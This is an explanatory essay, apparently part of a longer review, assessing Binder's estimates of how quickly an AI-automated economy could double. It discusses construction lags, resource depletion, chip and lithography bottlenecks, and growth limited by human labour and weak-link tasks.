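where *a* is the growth rate without a lag and *T* is the length of the lag in years. If *a* is 0.8 and *T* is half a year, *g* settles at about 0.59. It doesn't fall further because slower growth makes waiting less costly. If engineers doubled *a* to 1.6, growth would rise only to 0.98. The faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more it loses by waiting for buildings.

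In Binder's full calculation, with machines running at emergency utilisation and equipment taking about five weeks to enter service, growth depends on the structure lag as follows:

| Average structure lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 17 months |

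An economy could double in 17 months even though its buildings take about four years to finish, because builders would start new projects long before they finished the old ones. Ignoring wear, about three-fifths of all the construction work the economy had paid for would be in unfinished projects at any moment. Only an economy that had already been growing quickly for years could double this fast. An economy that was just starting would have no half-built plants to complete, so its first few years of growth would be much slower.

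Robots could speed up construction by working day and night. Binder thinks that robot crews and better logistics could cut construction to three to six months, which would make the average lag two to three months. Shortening the lag from a year to three months would raise the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.70. Making robots and computing free would add only about half as much, raising the rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.85, so construction speed may matter more than the cost of building robots.

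The third part of *The AI industrial explosion* gives each industry its own lag, including extra time to get complicated plants such as chip factories working. The resulting growth rate is 0.68 a year, so treating all structures alike in the first part made little difference. The lags are based on the fastest construction anyone has demonstrated, with no time for permits but a minimum for processes that can't be rushed, such as concrete hardening. They also exclude waiting lists, which now run to years for turbines and transformers. This is reasonable if turbine makers have grown along with their customers.

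### Poorer ore and scarcer oil

A growing economy has to dig up poorer ore, which takes more equipment for each tonne of metal. Copper is the clearest example. Mined ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining roughly 800 million tonnes more, as much as in all of history.

Binder assumes that halving the copper content of ore doubles the rock a mine must process per tonne of copper, and therefore doubles the equipment it needs. In an economy twice today's size, the poorest ore worth mining would contain about 0.37% copper, and each tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much mining capital as it does today. At five times today's size, the ore would contain 0.25% copper and each tonne would take twice as much capital. At ten times, it would contain about 0.15% and each tonne would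 take 3.3 times as much. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Mining is such a small part of the economy that even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. A growing economy needs iron more than any other metal, and there is plenty of it in ore not much poorer than today's.

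The estimate for a tenfold economy is less convincing. If capital contained the same proportion of copper as now, such an economy would need about 8 billion tonnes, but the estimates Binder cites put total resources at 5–6 billion. He acknowledges that extrapolation probably breaks down at about this point. At one doubling every 1.2 years, the economy would reach this size in four years, and it would have to use aluminium for much of its wiring. Aluminium is abundant, and an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one carrying the same current but only half as heavy. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as those with copper.

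Trammell and Korinek treat scarce resources more abstractly, supposing that some fixed resource, such as land, receives 5% of the economy's income, close to the upper end of estimates for natural resources today. As machines are added, each has less of the resource to work with, so in the long run the economy can grow only 20 times as fast as its technology improves. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth eventually settles at about 20% a year, a doubling time of three and a half years. But growth would slow gradually, since after a tenfold increase in machinery each machine would still produce 89% as much as before. This supports Binder's finding that resources would only slightly slow the first few doublings, though it also shows that his rate could not last forever without new technology.

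Oil would become a problem sooner, because people burn most of it instead of building with it. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, roughly as much as people have already used. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, and that reaching five times its present size would take 2,500–3,500 billion. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's. Coal could support an even larger one, but would do catastrophic damage to the climate. The first doublings might need less than these estimates suggest, because a fast-growing economy would expand heavy industry but not most of what people now consume.

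The headline doubling time of 1.2 years assumes that mines, oil wells and gas wells need twice as much capital as today. If oil and gas needed five times as much, growth would fall to 0.58 a year before accounting for construction lags, and replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries or nuclear power would lower it to around 0.45–0.50. The 1.2-year figure is therefore most believable for the first doubling or two. Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one for an economy that has stopped burning fossil fuels.

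### How earlier estimates reached about a year

Hanson based his 18-month doubling time on assumptions about how much each kind of input contributes to output, not on factory data. When he raised the contributions of all inputs by 20% and adjusted technology so that growth before machine intelligence stayed the same, the doubling time fell to less than six months. His 18-month figure is close to Binder's partly by luck.

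Hanson also mentioned a projection from the history of world growth, whose median prediction was that around 2025 output would start doubling every one to two years. He warned that the projection was very uncertain, and no such speed-up has happened so far.

Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates in the appendix to their Forethought note. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip.) At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce their own value. The doubling time would be shorter, because new factories would start producing before the two years were up. The one-product formula gives 1.4 years if nothing wears out and 1.8 years if 10% of the capital wears out every year.

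They then adjusted the two-year figure to a year or less. They raised it because factories take time to build and robots cost money. They lowered it because robots could work at night, and because they guessed that management by very capable AI might make doubling two to four times faster. The two-year figure is based on solid data, but it covers only manufacturing and leaves out the power stations, mines and roads that factories depend on. Most of the reduction comes from the guess about management.

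Their second estimate is of how quickly a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assumed a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive as the average worker, so it would produce $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They didn't accept this as a doubling time, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If owners now spread that cost over ten years, a robot population that doubled every year would have to cover it ten times as fast. After allowing for this and for the difficulty of building factories quickly, they settled on one to two years. They then reduced it to about one year or less, reasoning that AI would replace paid engineers and managers. They rightly put less weight on this method, because it starts from wages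 and prices that would change completely once robots were common. The appendix concludes with "a few years", while the main text suggests around one.

A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* separately estimated that a machine shop with human staff could double its capital in about a year. The reader described this estimate as much cruder, and a machine shop presumably buys its steel and electricity from elsewhere. Still, the estimate is some evidence that machine tools can quickly make more machine tools, which is consistent with Binder's tables.

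### Weaknesses in the method

Input-output tables have a good record for smaller changes. According to Binder, Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed them, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But the economy didn't shift to making mostly machinery and buildings in those five years.

One problem is that the tables describe the average existing plant, while an expanding economy would build new plants, which should usually be more productive. *The AI industrial explosion* cites official data showing that the top tenth of plants in a typical manufacturing industry produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes about a third of this gap to things that AI could plausibly improve, such as management, and the rest to measurement errors, location and pricing.

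New plants may also cost more than their value in the official data, which subtract depreciation. A ten-year-old press might be worth half its original price on paper and still stamp nearly as many parts as a new one, but doubling the number of presses means buying new ones at full price. If new machinery in the one-product economy cost 50% more than its book value, the doubling time would rise from 1.04 to 1.65 years. The real effect could be smaller, because older machines often break down more and produce less. But the higher cost could easily cancel out the advantage of better plants.

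The tables also measure everything in dollars. A "dollar of steel" can mean the amount of steel that a dollar bought in 2017, whatever happens to the price later. The bigger problem is that each category contains many different things. A dollar of semiconductors might buy simple controllers or advanced AI chips, and the calculation assumes that the same equipment can make either. Using 45 categories instead of 398 lowers the US growth rate from 0.61 to 0.54. Even finer categories might change it again, and Binder thinks they would raise it.

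Broad categories can also hide a shortage. If only one company could make a vital machine, and it couldn't expand quickly, the tables would combine its output with that of many products that are easier to make. Binder, writing as djbinder, doubted that advanced chips were such a bottleneck, but said he had not investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

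The method also assumes that every industry keeps using its inputs in the same proportions, which probably makes the estimate too low overall. Factories now spend heavily on machines that save labour, and much of that spending would be wasteful if labour were nearly free. They could also replace scarce materials, for example by using aluminium instead of copper. Binder's later calculations allow for such changes and give a rate roughly twice as high, but they involve more guesswork.

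Expanding heavy industry this much is harder to assess. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is today, and basic metals' share is 11 times. The calculation assumes that ten steelworks need exactly ten times the inputs of one. Production often gets cheaper as an industry grows, through experience and specialisation, but larger industries can also run out of good sites, cooling water and nearby ore. No economy like this has been observed, so there is little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

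### How far to trust the result

Most of the detailed evidence for a one-year doubling time comes from one researcher, Binder, who trained as a physicist and works mainly on biosecurity. His series grew out of a project that Holden Karnofsky started and others had contributed to. Several people commented on drafts, but the series has not been peer reviewed. Binder wrote the appendices "with heavy AI assistance" and calls them less polished than the main text, but they contain the equations, the data sources and the estimates of how quickly ore and oil would run out.

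The series also seems to be a work in progress. In May 2026, he made the robot and computing costs more realistic, which moderately lowered his growth rates. The main text says that building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves, but an appendix puts the limit at about twice the present capital stock. The third part of the series quotes a rate of 0.63 from the first part, but the first part's table gives 0.66 for the same lags. These differences wouldn't change the main result, but they suggest that the rates aren't reliable to two decimal places.

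No independent replication seems to have appeared, although the data are public. The closest outside check is the wider debate about growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments over whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They identified the rapid expansion of an AI workforce as one of three main reasons to think it could, and examined nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks. Their review doesn't test Binder's numbers.

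For the one-product economy to take ten years to double, it would need about four and a half times as much capital for each unit of output as the calculation assumes. Ordinary errors in the data are unlikely to be that large. US manufacturing already adds value worth about half of its capital every year, which implies a doubling time of under two years if the economy could reinvest all of it. Much slower growth would more likely come from something the calculation assumes away, such as physical work that machines can't do or AI that needs far more computing than a human brain.

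## How long the changeover from today's industry would take

A doubling time of about a year applies only to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's rich economies make mostly consumer goods and services, so they would grow much more slowly at first, even if machines could do all the work.

Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, but only 5 of them make new capital. Each of those 5 makes one new unit a year, and every new unit goes into making still more capital. The capital-making part doubles every year, from 5 units to 10, 20, 40 and 80. But total capital grows from 100 units to 105, 115, 135 and 175, so it still hasn't doubled after four years. It grows by 5% in the first year and about 30% in the fourth.

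### Growing from a seed

The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* begins with a simple model of this process. An automated sector starts with nothing, reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. The rest of the economy, whose yearly output *Y* stays constant, also sends it a share *s* of that output every year. The automated sector's capital, *K*, therefore grows by

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*,

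and after *t* years it has reached

*K* = (*sY* / *g*) × (e<sup>*gt*</sup> − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output takes *k* units of capital, this happens when *K* = *kY*, after

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) years.

About 13% of US GDP now goes into structures, equipment and housing. Suppose all of it went to the automated sector, and that *g* is 0.6 a year and *k* is 3. Then

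*T* = (1/0.6) × ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 / 0.13) ≈ 4.5 years.

If the automated sector received only 0.1% of GDP instead of 13%, the first doubling would take about 12.5 years. That is less than three times as long, even though the investment is 130 times smaller, because the sector needs only about seven more doublings of 14 months each to make up the difference. The growth rate *g* matters more than the investment share *s*. Halving *s* from 13% adds about a year to the first doubling, while halving *g* adds almost two and a half years.

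The 13% figure is an upper limit because it includes money now spent replacing worn-out equipment. If all of that went to robots and automated factories, the old economy would shrink. On the other hand, *k* = 3, though roughly right for today's economy, looks too high for the automated sector. A sector that can grow by 0.6 a year must produce 0.6 units for each unit of capital, so it needs only about 1.7 units of capital to match one unit of GDP. Using 1.7 instead of 3 shortens the first doubling from 4.5 years to 3.6.

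A bigger problem is that the model assumes money can buy whatever the automated sector needs. If investors suddenly wanted ten times as many machine tools, nobody could sell them that many. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first and bring idle factories back into use. He thinks the boom might even draw more people into factory work for a while. We have to look at each industry separately to find out how long such shortages would last.

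### The fastest route for 71 industries

Binder did this with the 2017 US input-output tables, grouped into 71 industries. He imagined a planner who decides how much each industry produces and where to add capacity. An industry can produce anything from nothing up to the most its equipment allows. For every product,

new capital ≤ output − materials used up − replacements − consumption.

The planner cannot use a surplus of shoes to make up for a shortage of steel. Consumption and net exports stay at today's level, so living standards neither fall nor rise. (Later versions let consumption grow.)

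The planner aims to end with the largest possible economy, in the mix of products that grows fastest. Over a long enough period, a different goal would change the plan very little. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years should still spend most of that time expanding machinery and metals, then switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip does best to get on the motorway early and leave it only near the destination.

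The table shows how many years the planner needs to multiply the output of utilities, the industry that supplies electricity and gas. Binder uses this output as a measure of energy supply.

| Energy supply | Free labour, current hours | Robots and computing at full cost, current hours | Robots and computing at full cost, emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
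| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

At current hours, the economy's first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then it has almost reached its fastest-growing mix, in which it would double every 1.3 years.

Emergency utilisation brings the first doubling forward by almost two years, compared with only about two months if robots and computing were free. Factories that run longer hours make more machinery from the start, when machinery is scarcest. They could also use power stations that are partly idle at night, since US utilities use only about 73% of their capacity on average.

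These figures assume no delay between making new capital and using it. If the delay averages six months, the first doubling at emergency utilisation takes 4.1 years instead of 2.4, and the second takes another 1.9. With a one-year delay, the first takes 5.6 years and the second another 2.2. Binder therefore says that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

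That four-year estimate includes construction lags and emergency utilisation. He gives no figure for construction lags at current working hours. If a six-month lag added as much time at current hours as it does at emergency utilisation, the first doubling would take about six years. Four years is the better estimate for a fully automated economy, because its factories would have little need to keep to human shifts. Six might be closer if every factory still needed people for some of the work.

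### Why energy is slower than robots

In Binder's calculation, machinery and metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and energy is the slowest of the industries that matter most for growth. Machinery can double quickly because the United States now makes very little of it compared with what a fast-growing economy would need, so doubling the industry takes only a small share of the country's steel, electronics and factory space.

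Energy supply is already large, and households keep using their share of it. To double the supply, the planner must add about as many power stations and power lines as the country has now. Power stations also need a lot of capital per dollar of annual electricity sales. Producing that much equipment takes years, even after the machinery industry has grown several times over.

Binder thinks energy is the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs it. This is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but it would miss early growth in some kinds of output. If factories could make twice as many machines within months, a government that wanted drones more than growth could have far more drones years before the energy supply doubled.

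The number of robots at work rises from almost none to about 20 million in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, at emergency utilisation and a cost of $30,000 each. If the number is doubling every year, factories built about 10 million of those 20 million within the past year. This is similar to the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière thought plausible three years after demand took off.

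Binder's results are weaker evidence about parts, though, because his tables treat a robot as a mixture of ordinary machinery, electronics, car parts and electrical equipment, so they could not reveal a shortage of reducers. His calculation also leaves out the time it would take to open the first robot factories.

The robots themselves would use little of the energy. At about one kilowatt each, 20 million robots would draw 20 gigawatts, and by Binder's estimates the computers controlling them would need about 8 gigawatts more. US power stations generate roughly 500 gigawatts on average. Most of the new electricity would have to go to the expanding factories, mines and steelworks.

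### Tearing down what exists

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. To test whether converting some of this capital would speed up the changeover, Binder let the planner demolish it and reuse a fraction of what went into it. Even when that fraction was unrealistically high, energy supply doubled only a few months sooner.

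One reason is that people are using most of these assets, and the planner is not allowed to reduce consumption. Another is that houses are of little use for building factories. Letting the planner delay purchases of new cars and refrigerators, as governments did in the Second World War, had a negligible effect, because durable goods make up less than 2% of consumption in the tables.

Converting factories would still be of some use. Tesla avoided putting up a new building by converting a car plant to make robots, and an early start would matter most when robots were scarce. But such conversions could do little to speed up the much larger job of doubling the energy supply.

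### The dispute over chips

A commenter on the first part of Binder's series thought advanced chip production might be the hardest thing to double every year, while still expecting fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for slow construction by starting more chip plants at once. The commenter answered that this depends on whether huge spending can quickly expand a very complex industry with long lead times, and suggested that chips might limit growth by the fourth doubling, if not the first.

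The 71-industry calculation cannot settle this, because it groups chips with other electronics. It also keeps US trade at today's level, so the planner has to expand American production of everything, including machines that American chipmakers now import. The most important of these come from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The United States accounted for 13% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, and Taiwan and South Korea together for 63% (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

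A cutting-edge chip plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay on LessWrong. If chip production had to double every 1.2 years and each plant took three years, companies would have to start plants today for nearly six times today's production. Binder is right that an economy could afford this if chips were a small part of its capital. But nobody would have started those plants before the changeover began, so for the first two years or more, extra chips could come only from existing plants and the ones already under construction.

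But energy supply would also take about four years to double, so chip plants started at the beginning could open by then. Construction time alone wouldn't make chip production expand more slowly than energy supply, if there are enough machines to put in the plants.

Production of lithography machines may be harder to expand. ASML has capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to add 30% for 2027, and is considering another 30% for 2028 (ASML 2026). At 30% a year, its yearly production would double in 2.6 years. It can grow faster for a while. On ASML's earnings call, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that the 2026 total would be more than 50% above 2025's.

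Fouquet now expects demand for ASML's machines to exceed planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, and the company is looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that some customers already want to order machines for 2030. ASML might expand faster if it were sure that demand would last, so its plans don't show what is physically possible. Still, ASML plans to grow by about a third next year even though it is very profitable and has more demand than it can meet, so annual doubling in the first years of a changeover looks unlikely without much faster methods.

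Chip production depends on all the machines in use, including those from earlier years. Suppose roughly 300 EUV machines were working at the start of 2026. Adding 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would bring the total to 560, so the number would double in a little over three years. Upgrades that let older machines print more wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) would make chip output double somewhat sooner.

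Prices also suggest that chipmakers are struggling to keep up with demand. *Semiconductor Growth Forecasts Are Fantasy … Correction Is Inevitable* (Nenni, 2026) reports that worldwide chip sales in April 2026 were 106.3% higher than a year earlier. But TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the market's growth at only 11% in constant dollars and attributes most of the growth in sales to higher prices. The two figures may cover different periods, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much of the growth came from prices. Still, it fits the prediction that a sudden investment boom would raise the price of physical goods before it raised production much.

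### How many chips the robots would need

A shortage of advanced chips would slow the changeover only if robots needed a large share of them. If matching a human brain takes as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate, a server with eight AI chips could control about 30 robots working around the clock, so 20 million robots would need about 5.3 million chips.

There is no exact conversion from chips to lithography machines, so the table is based on the assumption that one EUV machine could do the EUV lithography for a million AI chips a year. It shows how many machines would have to run for a year to supply the chips for 20 million robots.

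| Computing per robot | AI chips | EUV machines, working for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 5.3 million | about 5 |
| 10 times as much | 53 million | about 53 |
| 100 times as much | 530 million | about 530 |

At the central estimate, the robots would need less than a tenth of the EUV machines that ASML expects to ship this year. If they needed ten times as many, that would be nearly a whole year's shipments, which would be difficult but possible over four years. If they needed a hundred times as many, that would be almost every EUV machine in the world at the end of 2028, and the supply of chips would clearly limit robot production.

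The dispute therefore depends mostly on how efficient the AI is. Carlsmith's plausible range includes all three rows, but AI has been getting cheaper to run, which favours Binder. The commenter's suggestion that chips might become the limit after several doublings is also plausible, because hundreds of millions of robots would need at least ten times as many chips as 20 million robots, and chip production would have to keep doubling almost every year to supply them.

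Robots would also compete for chips with AIs doing research, management and other desk work, and ASML's customers already expect shortages even without demand from a large robot workforce. If a robot paid for itself in weeks, robot makers could outbid many of those users, but perhaps not those using a superintelligence to design better chips.

Another commenter pointed out that less advanced chips should be much easier to make in large numbers, because they don't require EUV machines. Such chips are good enough for motors and sensors, and a larger number of them could also do some of an AI's computing. But older chips use more electricity for the same work, so relying on them would increase the demand for energy, and energy supply is already the slowest part of the changeover.

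### What could lengthen or shorten it

Binder's planner knows years in advance what every industry will need. Companies would have to guess, and some would build factories before there was enough electricity to run them. The calculation also starts with a mature automated economy, whereas investors might hesitate at first and the first robot construction crews would probably be slower than later ones. The changeover would therefore take longer than calculated.

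Binder doubts that slow adoption would matter much. He expects businesses to take on AI workers more the way they hire skilled people than the way they adopted trains or cars, and he notes that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. He also thinks a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting the date when fast growth will begin. But a two-year delay would stretch a four-year changeover after AGI arrives to six years, and it could also decide which country leads.

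Starting from the US economy may make the changeover look slower than it would be for the world as a whole. The United States imports much of its machinery and electronics, but the planner cannot buy any more of them from abroad. Countries that already make more machinery and metals would have less to change. Binder guesses that China could grow somewhat faster than the United States once fully automated.

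By the time AGI arrives, companies may also have built many more robots, chip plants and power stations than they have now. In the seed model, this early automation would save the most time if investors were slow to act once AGI arrived. Suppose the automated sector started with capital worth 10% of GDP instead of none, with *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3 as before. The first doubling would take 3.9 years instead of 4.5 if investors put in 13% of GDP each year, and 5.6 years instead of 12.5 if they put in only 0.1%.

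## How far output could grow with human hands or partial automation

Binder's growth rates assume that machines do all the work. A superintelligence could still direct human workers if robots stayed poor at everything, and if robots were poor only at some tasks, people could move into those while machines did the rest. Output could grow a great deal either way, but the supply of human labour would eventually limit it.

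### People directed by AI

Davidson and Hadshar describe how AI might direct manual workers. Each worker would wear sensors, such as a phone with a camera and microphone, so that an AI could follow the job and give advice in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate many people on a large project by adjusting the plan as they worked. Their Forethought note estimates the effect on physical output by multiplying three factors:

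| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 |
| More manual workers | about 2 |
| All three together | 12, rounded to about 10 |

The figure for worker productivity comes from studies within firms, where the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Coaching should close part of this gap, since beginners make fewer mistakes when an expert is watching. But advice can't give workers strength, stamina or the manual skill that comes from practice. Many factory workers also have to keep pace with a machine, and coaching a furnace operator won't make the furnace melt steel twice as fast.

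The figure for organisations looks too high. Forethought puts the top firms at about three times the average firm's productivity, which would mean a 200% gain. Binder thinks AI could plausibly close about a third of the 50% gap between the top tenth of plants and the average, which would raise output by something like 17%. Good firms also tend to hire good workers, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the same advantage twice.

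The number of manual workers would rise because AI would take over office work. Jones and Tonetti assume that about half of US pay goes to cognitive work. Office workers usually earn more than manual workers, so they are probably less than half of the workforce, and moving all of them into manual jobs would not quite double the number of manual workers. But industry could also recruit people from shops and restaurants, so the industrial workforce might more than double.

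### What wartime aircraft plants achieved

American aircraft plants in the Second World War show how much an industry can gain from reorganising in an emergency. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) studies these plants using their monthly reports. In May 1940, President Roosevelt set a goal of building 50,000 planes during the war. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to do this, but the industry built about 100,000 in 1944 alone.

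Most of the increase came from extra workers and factory space. After January 1942, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold, so the plants were making roughly 35–40% more aircraft with the same labour and space. Measured by total weight, the gain was about 250%, because later planes were much bigger. The true gain was presumably in between, since a heavy bomber takes more work than a trainer, but probably not in proportion to its weight.

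This gain came even though the average working week in a typical plant fell from nearly 50 hours in 1942 to about 45. Before the war, workers had built aircraft almost by hand to each customer's specifications. Wartime plants switched to standard designs, interchangeable parts and production lines. They also bought more parts from other plants and worked to reduce absenteeism.

The government tended to give orders to plants that it expected to deliver, which makes it hard to tell whether large orders made plants more productive. Ilzetzki therefore looked at changes in military strategy, such as a shift from fighters to bombers, which changed plants' orders for reasons unrelated to their efficiency. A 1% increase in demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was about 60% larger in plants that had been using their equipment most intensively.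 This suggests that managers found improvements when they could no longer just add shifts. A superintelligence could presumably find many of the same improvements without waiting for a crisis.

However, aircraft plants had unusual room to improve. The average plant dated from 1934, and carmakers had already shown how to run a production line. Modern car factories already have production lines, so they can't repeat the gains from adopting them. Field's figures for manufacturing as a whole show that productivity fell between 1941 and 1948.

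Suppose we replace Davidson and Hadshar's factors for workers and organisations with the aircraft plants' gain of 1.4 to 3.5 times. If the workforce still doubles, output rises by a factor of 2.8 to 7, or one and a half to nearly three doublings. A superintelligence might do better than wartime managers, so a tenfold rise is possible but seems optimistic.

Some of the extra workers could use existing machines at night. Aircraft plants normally ran for about 60 of the 168 hours in a week, or 35% of the time. At the height of the emergency they reached only 52%, so they got about 50% more from the same equipment. A larger increase would require new machines and buildings.

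### Why the rise would happen only once

These sources of growth run out once everyone who can do manual work is doing it as productively as people can, because better direction can't then raise output any further. The workforce grows slowly, and a child born today won't join it for about two decades. Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows by 1% a year and that people get better at any given task by 0.5% a year. With no other improvements, those rates would double output in about 46 years.

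If output rose tenfold over ten years, it would grow by about 26% a year and double every three years. Growth would then fall back, though the faster rate would look permanent while it lasted. Binder estimates that an economy that manufactured its own workers could keep doubling roughly every year.

The two economies might grow at similar speeds at first, because both would have to build power stations, factories and machine tools. Binder's planner takes about four years to double the electricity supply and two more to double it again, even with machines doing all the work. If people directed by AI could build equally fast, the lack of robots would not slow growth until output had risen between 2.8-fold and tenfold, which would take roughly five to eight years. That assumption is optimistic, since millions of workers would have to learn construction and machine-building in the first few years.

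### Weak links

If robots could do most physical tasks but not all, the remaining tasks could become weak links that limit output. How much they would limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use more of one task to make up for less of another. It is the percentage by which the relative quantities of two tasks change when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5 and wiring becomes 10% more expensive relative to casting, firms use about 5% less wiring relative to casting. At an elasticity of zero, tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, just as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame.

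For tasks of equal weight, the production function that Jones and Tonetti use is

output = [average of *y*<sup>(*σ* − 1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ* − 1)</sup>,

where *y* is the amount of each task and *σ* is the elasticity. When *σ* is below 1, the inner exponent is negative. A task with unlimited output then adds zero to the average, and total output stays finite. At an elasticity of 1 or more, unlimited output of one task would be enough to make total output unlimited.

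In a simple example, 100 workers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, and each produces one unit. Machines then make the output of 95 tasks unlimited, and all the workers move to the other five, so each of those has 20 workers instead of one. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, total output rises 20-fold. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the task quantities, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. The unlimited tasks add nothing to that average, so it falls from 1 to 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025, and output rises 400-fold. The additional factor of 20 comes from using the unlimited tasks to make up for the scarce ones.

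If a share *m* of tasks stays manual, the most that output can rise is

(1/*m*)<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>.

| Tasks that stay manual | No substitution | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 72-fold | 400-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold |

In the worst case, where no substitution is possible, output could double only a little over twice if 20% of tasks are still manual, and more than four times if 5% are.

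Growth would usually slow before output reached the ceiling, but not necessarily soon. If 5% of tasks were manual and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, a 100-fold increase in the automated tasks would raise output 83-fold, so the manual tasks would hardly slow the first six doublings. If automated tasks could not substitute for manual ones at all, output would grow as fast as the automated tasks until it had grown 20-fold, and then stop growing.

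The example assumes everyone can do the remaining work equally well. If only half of the workers could, every ceiling in the table would be half as high. The ceilings also depend on whether the 5% refers to the tasks people do now or to all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of the tasks in US private business by 2023, so workers have already moved into the remaining fifth. If 5% of all tasks stayed manual, the number of workers per manual task would rise less than fourfold from today. By their formulas, output could then rise only about 4-fold with no substitution and 25-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. Binder's guess that a few per cent of tasks would be too hard for machines refers to work people do now, so it should be compared with the higher ceilings.

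### Why Jones and Tonetti expect slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on seventy years of American data. They estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. But if machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the remaining tasks soon limit output. If machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth in private business since then would not have happened.

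Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is low. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income paid for computing has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. People did not buy enough extra computing to make up for its falling price, as we should expect if other tasks were holding output back. The March 2026 version of the paper uses an elasticity of 0.3, in line with the average of published estimates for capital and labour.

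Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which is close to having superintelligence but no robots. They assume this work accounts for a third of GDP. Output would rise by only 18% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5.

This is far below Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold rise, partly because the calculation doesn't move any office workers into manual jobs or add any capital. Doubling both the manual workforce and the capital would double the resulting output, to about 2.4 times today's. The calculation also assumes that better computers don't make anyone better at purely manual tasks, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to coach manual workers. The aircraft plants gained more than 18% from reorganisation under human managers, so 18% seems too low for industries that still have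 much to improve.

The full model also lets automation speed up research, which produces better machines and leads to more automation. Growth accelerates, but slowly. In the January 2026 version, which used an elasticity of 0.5, output was only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the March version, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, and income becomes infinite around 2060. (In practice this means that the model stops working.)

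The feedback in the January version is weak. The growth rate rises roughly in proportion to income to the power of 0.4, so income has to grow almost sixfold before the growth rate doubles. Starting from 1.4% a year, the explosion would take 178 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) concludes more generally that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

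These numbers are sensitive to the rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

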